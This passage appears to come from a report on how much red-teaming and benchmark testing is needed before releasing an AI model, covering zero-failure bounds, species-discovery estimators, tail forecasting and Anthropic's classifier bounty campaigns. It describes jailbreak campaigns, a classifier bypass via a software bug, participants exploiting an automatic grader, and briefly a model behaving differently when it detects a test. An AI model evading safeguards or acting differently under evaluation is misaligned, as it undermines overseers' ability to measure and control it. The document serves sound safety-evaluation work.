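| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
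| The odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The number of trials needed depends on what failure rate counts as acceptable. Kaur chose half the dangerous rate because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement, but a model that fails half as often is hard to tell apart from the dangerous one. With a dangerous rate of 1%, a tenfold reduction in the odds that the model is dangerous takes 458 trials without a failure. It would take 230 if an acceptable model never failed.

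A single failure can even support a claim of safety under this scheme. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one. This is reasonable if the developer is worried about how often a chatbot is rude, but not reassuring if the one failure was a working recipe for nerve gas, because the unacceptable rate should then have been set far below 1%.

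For very rare failures, the table's numbers become impractical. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of danger once the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is this rare, since hardly anyone has measured it. A developer can get around the limit by counting partial help as a failure, which makes failures common enough to measure. But then the bound applies to partial help, and the developer still needs a separate argument about full help.

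### How much evidence a release needs

The target ratio τ follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has an expected cost of L times the probability that the model is dangerous. Delaying has an expected cost of 1 times the probability that it is acceptable. Releasing is therefore the cheaper choice when the odds of danger are no higher than 1/L. Since a clean result multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, the developer needs:

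likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

Kaur works through a case in which an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even. The ratio must then be 0.01 or lower, which is the bottom row of the table. The developer needs 915 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the developer instead starts with a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, 478 trials are enough at the 1% rate.

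For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, an L of 100 may seem far too low. Raising it to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials, to 1,829 at the 1% rate, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of L. Lowering the unacceptable failure rate by a factor of 100, by contrast, multiplies the trials by about 100. So two people who disagree greatly about how bad a catastrophe would be may want similar amounts of testing if they agree on the failure rate to test for. They probably won't agree on that rate, since the person who fears a worse catastrophe will usually tolerate fewer failures.

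The prior odds are the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to set them optimistically. One response is to report a cautious-looking 95% bound instead of a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire when someone uses the bound in a later decision, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". If a developer publishes its prior odds and its value of L, a sceptic can at least try different numbers and see whether the decision changes.

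### An expert campaign is one trial

Experts adapt each message to the model's earlier refusals, so their messages aren't independent. If an expert sends 300 messages without finding a failure, it would therefore be wrong to put n = 300 into the formula and report a failure rate below 1%. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the mathematics in its own favour.

The 300 messages all came from one expert's knowledge and ideas. If the expert started with a wrong idea about the model's weaknesses, every message may have failed for the same reason. The whole campaign is therefore one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start over without building on what the first expert learned.

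Even an expensive red-teaming programme may have very few trials when they are counted this way. With three clean campaigns, the zero-failure bound is 63%, so a model that would fail in 63% of such campaigns would still pass all three by luck 5% of the time. Ten clean campaigns lower the bound to 26%. A developer that reports thousands of hours of red-teaming could have run hundreds of trials or only a handful, depending on how independently its testers worked.

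### Discrimination and positive controls

One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts, because a good expert is much more likely than a fixed prompt to find a weakness. How much evidence it provides depends on what Kaur calls *discrimination*, which compares how often a procedure succeeds against dangerous models and against acceptable ones.

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. It finds nothing in the other 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is therefore nine times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a clean result, so a clean result cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur measures this in bits, each of which halves the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. A benchmark that treats a failure rate of 0.1% as unacceptable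 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrative and weren't estimated from a real red-teaming procedure.

In the screening example, an average of 3.6 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones reached the experts. At these rates, one campaign on each would leave 0.36 dangerous models and 3.6 harmless ones with clean results, so the odds that a clean model is dangerous would be 1 to 10. A second round by new teams lowers the odds to 1 to 90, and a third to 1 to 810. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the odds must be no higher than 1 to 100, so the developer needs the third round. Over three rounds, about 27% of the harmless models will get at least one false alarm.

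This calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to catch a dangerous model the first team missed as any other dangerous model. That is optimistic, because the first team probably missed the models whose weaknesses are hard for anybody to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a similar problem in software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make systems extremely reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version would work when another failed. In experiments this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because the teams made similar errors and partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Red teams that learned from the same published jailbreaks will also miss some of the same weaknesses.

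A developer could also divide its testing hours among many short campaigns instead of running one long one. If a short campaign succeeds against 40% of dangerous models and 5% of acceptable ones, five clean results cut the odds of danger by a factor of ten. That is about the same as one clean result from the long campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The better choice depends on how quickly an expert's chance of success grows with time and on whether the five testers think differently from one another.

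A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough by itself. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one campaign of the better kind. This could happen if the testers count textbook chemistry as a success, since most acceptable models will supply it.

To learn how often a procedure catches dangerous models, a developer has to try it on positive controls, which are models already known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. The zero-failure bound applies to these trials too, so if the experts catch ten controls out of ten, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%. Showing that it is at least 90% takes 29 catches without a miss, and few developers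 will pay for 29 campaigns against models they already know are dangerous.

The control's flaws also have to be about as hard to find as those in the models the developer is worried about. A model with no safeguards is useless as a control for a test of safeguards, because any competent tester could get it to misbehave. A safeguarded model with a known but obscure weakness that the testers haven't heard about would be much better. Even with a good control, the procedure will look better than it is if the real model behaves differently when it detects a test.

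The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because a developer would need models it knew to be acceptable. Without a measurement, Kaur assumes a high rate, which is cautious because it understates how well the test distinguishes acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

### Prompts that resemble each other

The benchmark figures above assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often reword a few templates. A model that refuses one of ten versions of a question will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten refusals are weaker evidence than refusals of ten unrelated questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found this kind of dependence in widely used benchmarks.

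Survey statisticians correct for correlation within families of prompts by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within families. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that calculating the bound from the smaller number is a shortcut, and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

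*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by reusing 350 prompts across model versions and settings. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was worth about 1,716 independent responses, and the published error margins were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings were large enough to survive the correction. A test that finds no failures has less room for this kind of error, because its only result is an upper bound on the failure rate.

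Confusion about what to count can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer that graders judged worse than a standard refusal. That puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. The failure rate per answer is more relevant to users, but nobody can calculate it from what the company published.

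### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting one. A benchmark that sends each request once can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that nearly always does.

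*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared single answers with repeated sampling on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. When the researchers took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. The figure for the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

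The 74% may be too high, because an automated judge graded more than three million answers for each model. If the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to have answered about 63% of requests harmfully. The general finding is still believable, but the share of requests with at least one failure is very sensitive to small grading errors.

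Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it only measures failures on requests that testers have already thought of.

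### Real users and attackers

A clean result, even from a huge number of independent prompts, limits the failure rate only for prompts of the same kind. It sets no limit on failures among real users without an assumption about how the test resembles real use.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This is only weak evidence against the benchmarks, because most people ask chatbots about ordinary things and a safety benchmark should look different. The benchmarks should instead be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

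In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use tests with a few hundred queries to predict risks in a product that receives billions. They estimated each test query's probability of drawing a harmful answer, including queries that the model nearly always refuses. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added queries, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for such a long extrapolation, but the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

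The most serious problem with applying the zero-failure bound to misuse is that it describes typical requests, while attackers adapt their requests to find the worst case. Suppose one phrasing in a million defeats a model's safeguards. A million random prompts would probably produce about one failure, and a benchmark with 2,100 prompts would almost certainly produce none. But a person who learns from each refusal may find the phrasing in a week, after which it works every time and anyone can copy it. For a safeguard claim, the chance that a skilled campaign succeeds is therefore more informative than the failure rate per prompt, even though developers can measure that chance only crudely.

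### The older argument about reactors and aircraft

Engineers had a version of this debate in the early 1990s, when software began to control aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that if a system just met this standard, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

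Developers of AI models have an advantage in testing because they can run thousands of copies at once and a prompt takes seconds. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, saying that testers can measure very low failure rates when a system faces few real demands and those demands can be simulated quickly. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests practical. They added that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the system that marks the answers is right. The same doubts apply to a benchmark with a million prompts and an AI grader.

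"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a rule for judging a clean record. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and an observer began with no idea of its reliability, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. The same reasoning applies to prompts. A developer that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees 520 clean answers, should expect about a 50% chance that the next 520 will be clean, and only about a 5% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

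Any much stronger claim has to come from what the developer believed before the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants assurance that the typical time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must already believe that it is about a million. They looked for other sources of confidence, including a good record with similar products, and found that each helped a little but all of them together fell far short of the most extreme requirements. A developer that claims a one-in-a-million failure rate after 10,000 prompts without a failure is likewise relying mainly on something other than the prompts, and it should explain what that is.

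Even so, Littlewood and Strigini didn't reject testing. They thought the limit on what it can show depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and how much testing they can do. In 2011 they complained that even sympathetic readers had credited them with a universal limit. Designers can also avoid needing extreme reliability from any one component. British nuclear guidelines at the time never allowed anyone to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed to be safer had to have separate protection.

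*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test that was feasible. A utility company wanted to show that its reactor's shutdown software failed on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The target could be this modest because the software had a simpler backup system. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. Kaur's formula gives the same number for limiting false certification to 1% at that failure rate.

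Littlewood and Wright considered what should happen if the software failed. The regulator proposed fixing the fault and repeating the same test from the beginning. This ignores the failure as evidence against the system, though it sounds strict because it gives no credit for earlier successes. A system that gets unlimited attempts at the same test will also eventually pass by luck. For example, a model that fails on 1% of requests has a 5% chance of passing a 299-prompt test each time it is tested with fresh prompts. If the developer's fixes leave the overall failure rate unchanged, the model will more likely than not have passed by the 14th attempt.

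Under their alternative, the length of the next test depends on the results so far. If the reactor software fails on its first demand, it must then handle 6,634 more without failing. If it fails on its 1,000th, it must handle 5,635 more, and if it fails near the end of the test, the next test can be as short as 2,033 demands.

Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter version, because a tester who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 still doesn't know how the system will perform. There is a 1% chance that the rate is higher, and it could be almost any amount higher. They would instead require a stated probability that the system will get through a certain number of future demands without a failure. Under this requirement, the test that follows any failure must be longer than the original one, however late the failure occurred.

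Both versions assume that a fix does no harm. Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad repair could make the software much less reliable, and that their model doesn't allow for this. Retraining a language model to block one jailbreak can change its answers to unrelated requests, so clean results from before the fix may no longer apply. Reusing the old prompts also weakens the retest. The reactor test drew new demands at random, but a developer that trains its model on the prompts it failed and then reruns the same benchmark will learn mostly whether the training worked on those prompts.

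## Estimating the failures that testers have not yet found

Red teams often stop testing when new kinds of failure become rare. Early sessions keep producing them, but later sessions mostly repeat what the team has already seen, so the team concludes that it has found most of the kinds that exist. Some automated systems use the same rule. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack generator that stops when it runs out of prompts or reaches "diminishing returns in coverage".

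A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct kinds of failure found against the number of attempts. It usually rises steeply and then flattens. A team can't tell by eye whether the curve is flat enough, but ecologists have formulas for the same problem, which they face when counting the species in a forest.

### Failures that turn up only once

Suppose a team runs n independent trials and sorts the failures into types. Let f1 be the number of types that appeared exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next trial will reveal a new type is f1/n.

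Any of the n trials could have come last, and it would then have revealed a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the record. This is true of exactly f1 trials, so the next trial should reveal a new type about f1/n of the time.

A second formula, *Chao's lower bound*, estimates how many types nobody has seen yet. If f2 is the number of types that appeared exactly twice, the number of unseen types is at least about:

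f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

If every failure type is equally common and turns up λ times on average in a test of this length, the chances of seeing a given type zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 to λ to λ²/2. The number of unseen types is therefore about f1/λ, where f1 is the number of types seen once. If f2 is the number seen twice, λ is about 2 × f2/f1, and substituting this gives the formula f1²/(2 × f2). If some types are rarer than others, more will have gone unseen, so the formula gives a minimum.

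If a team runs 1,000 independent trials and finds six types of failure once and three types twice, the chance that the next trial reveals a new type is about 6/1,000, or 0.6%. The number of unseen types is at least about 6²/(2 × 3), or six.

If there are six unseen types, another 1,000 trials should reveal about four of them, which seems like a good reason to continue even though a 0.6% chance may seem low enough to stop. Longer forecasts are less reliable, however. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that a standard formula for predicting new discoveries can become unstable once the additional sample is larger than the original.

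### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these formulas to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software to make it crash. Böhme treated each input as an animal caught in the forest and each route through the software's code as a species. In one week-long test, a fuzzer called AFL attacked a widely used program for reading image files. These were the results after 12 and 24 hours:

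| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new route | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Routes seen once / twice | 447 / 70 | 95 / 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new route | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of routes found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have judged the search less complete after 24 hours than after 12. Böhme found that this measure could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier and showed that new routes had become about nine times as rare.

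Chao's formula was less steady. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 routes, and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was therefore too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a minimum, and the second was too low. Measured against the final count, AFL had found only about 94% of the routes after 24 hours, not the 97.9% estimated at the time.

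AFL never made the program crash. Any crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance of finding a crash is at most the chance of finding a new species. But if a developer only wants an upper bound on the chance of a failure nobody has seen, the zero-failure bound is about 30 times lower here. The species formulas are more useful when testers have already found several kinds of failure and want to know how many others there are.

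The meaning of the estimate also depends on who does the sampling. AFL's figures describe what AFL would find next, not what a person using the software would encounter. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) instead applies f1/n to reports from trial users, to estimate the share of users who will meet an unknown fault. That share matters more for a release decision than the number of faults, because ten faults in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

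The estimate f1/n, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common faults, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual simulations. A developer who wants a bound that usually holds has to add a margin for sampling error. In the invented example, a standard approximation gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.3%, roughly double the estimate of 0.6%.

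### Why the estimate can fail for red-teaming

Both formulas require independent trials, so they are unreliable when attackers adapt. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's prompts had lost 37% to 39% of their variety by the twelfth round in each of three runs, while its success rate was higher than at the start. The loss of variety was smaller after adjustment for changes in prompt length. An attacker that narrows its search will see the same few types of failure repeatedly, so f1 will fall. The estimate of undiscovered failures will then be low only because the attacker has stopped looking elsewhere.

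Adaptation can also make progress jump suddenly. Ten minutes into Böhme's test, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had used feedback from earlier inputs to reach a new part of the program. An expert who discovers a new way of approaching a model could make a similar jump after days of finding nothing.

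One remedy is to treat each campaign as one trial, as with the zero-failure bound. Suppose ten teams work separately, and four kinds of failure each appear in only one team's report. By the same reasoning, an eleventh team should find about 4/10, or 0.4, new kinds on average. With only ten teams, this estimate is crude. Its lowest possible value above zero is 0.1, and a developer shouldn't believe an estimate of zero from so few trials.

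Estimating the number of undiscovered failures from the overlap between two teams' findings doesn't work if the teams share ideas. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of failure, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the failures on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all failures, which implies a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are missing. Suppose instead that both teams had read the same published jailbreaks and nine failures were on both lists. The same calculation gives a total of about 13, and the teams appear to have found them all. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on incomplete computer logs and found that when the records depend on one another, it can fail badly without any sign of this in its output.

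The result also depends on what counts as a different type. In the example with 1,000 trials, if a reviewer decides that two of the six failures seen once are the same type, there are four types seen once and four seen twice, and Chao's bound falls from six unseen types to two. If the reviewer instead splits one of the types seen twice into two, the bound rises to 16. Software testers can use the route through the code to decide whether two failures are the same type, but jailbreaks have no comparable natural unit.

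Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* how much the choice of categories can matter in a different field. They sorted recordings from wearable movement sensors into 14 activities, then divided these by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement to get 78 categories. The estimated share of situations with too few examples rose with each division. With even finer categories, about 95% of the situations a device would encounter fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A red team that wants a reassuring number can get one by using broad categories, so it should fix its categories before testing begins.

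Grading errors tend to push the estimate in the opposite direction, because each false alarm can look like a new type of failure that appeared only once. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, the simple text-matching graders supplied with most automated tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 1% of 1,000 attempts succeed, such a grader will flag about nine real successes and 297 harmless answers. Someone needs to check the failures that appeared only once before putting them into the formula.

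The estimate's most important limitation is that it applies only to the methods the testers used. Wei and colleagues gave several methods the same number of prompts to attack GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Manual experts found 12 vulnerabilities, an older automated method found 23, and the new system found 47. The new system was still finding more after the other methods had levelled off. An equal number of prompts is a harsh limit for people, who may do better with more time and fewer prompts. But if the experts had stopped when their own discoveries levelled off, they would have missed at least 35 vulnerabilities.

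*ASTRA* (2025), which describes an automated red-teaming system, reports a similar experience in a competition to attack coding assistants. One assistant had seemed resilient, with 22% of attacks succeeding. After the team redesigned the system for the next round, more than 90% succeeded. The assistant's developers may also have changed it between rounds, so the redesign might not explain the whole difference.

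Even in ordinary software, it is unclear whether searching for flaws eventually exhausts them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI models find software vulnerabilities, describes one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. It also cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. When separate searchers rarely find the same flaws, many more probably remain undiscovered.

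### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast failures across a much larger number of queries, and their method doesn't require testers to sort failures into types. It starts from each query's chance of drawing a particular harmful behaviour from the model, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*.

Jones and colleagues measured this probability in three ways, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method that took the least computation was to calculate how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which can be done without generating any text. They also calculated the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. The most realistic method, which took the most computation, was to sample many answers to the same query and count how many contained the key word.

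To extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities, the researchers used *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods. It shows that the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of a few standard patterns. The pattern that Jones and colleagues assumed gives a simple relationship between the number of queries, n, and the highest elicitation probability among them, p:

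−ln p ≈ C ÷ nᵏ

They estimated the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a problem from a test in which the model refused every request.

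Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. But the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Overestimates are safer than underestimates here because they lead to extra testing.

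Most of these results used the measures that take little compute. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extend the same line to a million times as many queries as it tested, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

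The forecasts can also help a developer decide how to spend the rest of a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries from a cheap automated attacker and fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. When the difference between the two attackers was large, their choice was correct 79% of the time.

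Angell and colleagues later replaced the low-compute measures with direct estimates of the chance of a harmful answer. They also showed that a forecast can be unreliable if users phrase their questions differently from testers. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of complying with one harmful request, but a 19% chance with the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings. They could still predict the worst results in a larger set of reworded requests, but that set was only about twice the size of the one they had tested, and it came from the same source.

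*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an attempt to make the forecasts more accurate by changing the AI agents being tested. The agents are trained so that their worst results on a large set of new tasks are easier to predict from their results on a small set.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A developer that knows which output it is worried about can try to estimate that output's probability directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how to do this in very small models, where the estimates could be checked. Wu and Hilton chose words that a model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and calculated the true probabilities from more than four billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few to expect even one example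 of the chosen word by chance.

*Importance sampling* did best. It searches for inputs that produce the rare word, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs were. The other approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the activity that would produce the word. This was less accurate, but it can work when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Importance sampling usually returns zero in that case, and a developer could mistake the zero for evidence of safety.

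*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which also used small models, introduced a method that produces fewer of these false zeros. The new method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, an older method could be preferable because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe would probably choose the older method and accept some false alarms.

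Other work in 2026 has moved to larger models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers and repeatedly shift effort towards those that seem most likely to become harmful. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, this does not require building an unsafe version of the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is aimed at agents, for which brute force takes especially large amounts of computation because each trial may be a long task.

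These methods estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a particular prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how often a rare prompt causes an extreme response, without access to the model's internals. They divide the problem into steps that each need only a modest number of samples. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and so on, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

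Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but don't help anyone build a weapon. Length is a convenient measure because it varies by degree, whereas a flat refusal may not show how close the model came to complying. The prompts were artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

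OpenAI has used a more realistic method to estimate failures in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers removed identifying details from conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. The rate of bad replies predicted the rate after release, and the new model was about as likely to suspect it was being tested as it was in real use. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, this method can't measure behaviour that is too rare to appear in the sample. Past conversations also contain few examples of attacks that people will invent for the new model.

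### Which stopping decision each method can support

| Method | What has to be true | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | Trials are independent and graders sort failures consistently | Whether the same testers should continue with the same methods |
| Chao's lower bound | The same conditions hold, with enough types seen once and twice | Whether the list of known failures has large gaps |
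| Extreme-value forecast | Real queries resemble the test queries, and the pattern among the worst ones continues | Whether a harm that testers never saw is likely with many more queries |
| Rare-output estimation | The developer can specify the prompts and recognise the harmful output | Whether a known failure is rare enough to accept |
| Simulated deployment | Future conversations resemble past ones | Whether misbehaviour in ordinary use is too common for release |

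None of these methods can show that experts have searched long enough for a universal jailbreak, because a determined attacker won't choose prompts at random from any of these sources. They are better at showing that testing should continue. If a third of the failures in a campaign appeared only once, the team has clearly not finished, even if the estimate of undiscovered failures is unreliable.

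Before deciding to stop testing because the estimate is low, the developer should bring in people who use different methods and haven't seen the earlier results. If a new team finds a serious failure of a new kind, the flat curve reflected the first team's limits and the developer should keep testing. Several new teams finding nothing new is better evidence for stopping than the first team's flat curve.

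## How much skilled effort it takes to break a model's safeguards

For a safeguard claim, *effort to first success* is a more useful measure than a count of failures, which doesn't show how hard the failures were to find. It is the number of expert hours, the number of queries or the amount of money that attackers use before one of them gets through. Hardly anyone expects safeguards to be unbreakable, so a developer can usually claim only that breaking them takes more effort than most people trying to misuse the model will make.

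Each unit of effort leaves something out. An hour from a world-class attacker counts the same as an hour from a beginner. Queries are easy to count in the logs, but a script can send hundreds while a person is writing one. A cost estimate can cover both people's time and computing, but it depends on whose wages and tools the tester assumes.

Averaging the hours of only the successful testers can also understate the effort needed. Suppose one expert breaks a model after 10 hours, another after 30, and two more give up after 80 hours each. The successful experts averaged 20 hours, but the group spent 200 hours in total, or 100 for each success. The gap was much larger in the latest campaign that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, where the one person who found a serious weakness reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent about 1,736.

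### Anthropic's bounty campaigns

Anthropic's classifiers are separate AI models that check what users send and what the main model writes, and block anything that breaks a set of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the campaign behind the company's claim that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. The researchers' best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

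Participants had to find a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To pass, each answer had to score at least half as high as an unprotected model's, as in Anthropic's later campaigns. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and told participants how the defence was built. For most of the campaign, they could also submit a second time after learning which answers had passed. Few real attackers would get that kind of help, and a beginner might not know whether an answer was correct.

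None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but Sharma and colleagues think many of the high scores came from exploiting the automatic grader and the answers were much less useful than they looked. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant answered more than six questions, even across several reports.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. This is fair in a study of classifiers, but the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

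The choice of questions also affected the result. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest, the same participants might well have found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, compared with the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts. Participants earned their reward once the answers they got from the model had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have led to one.

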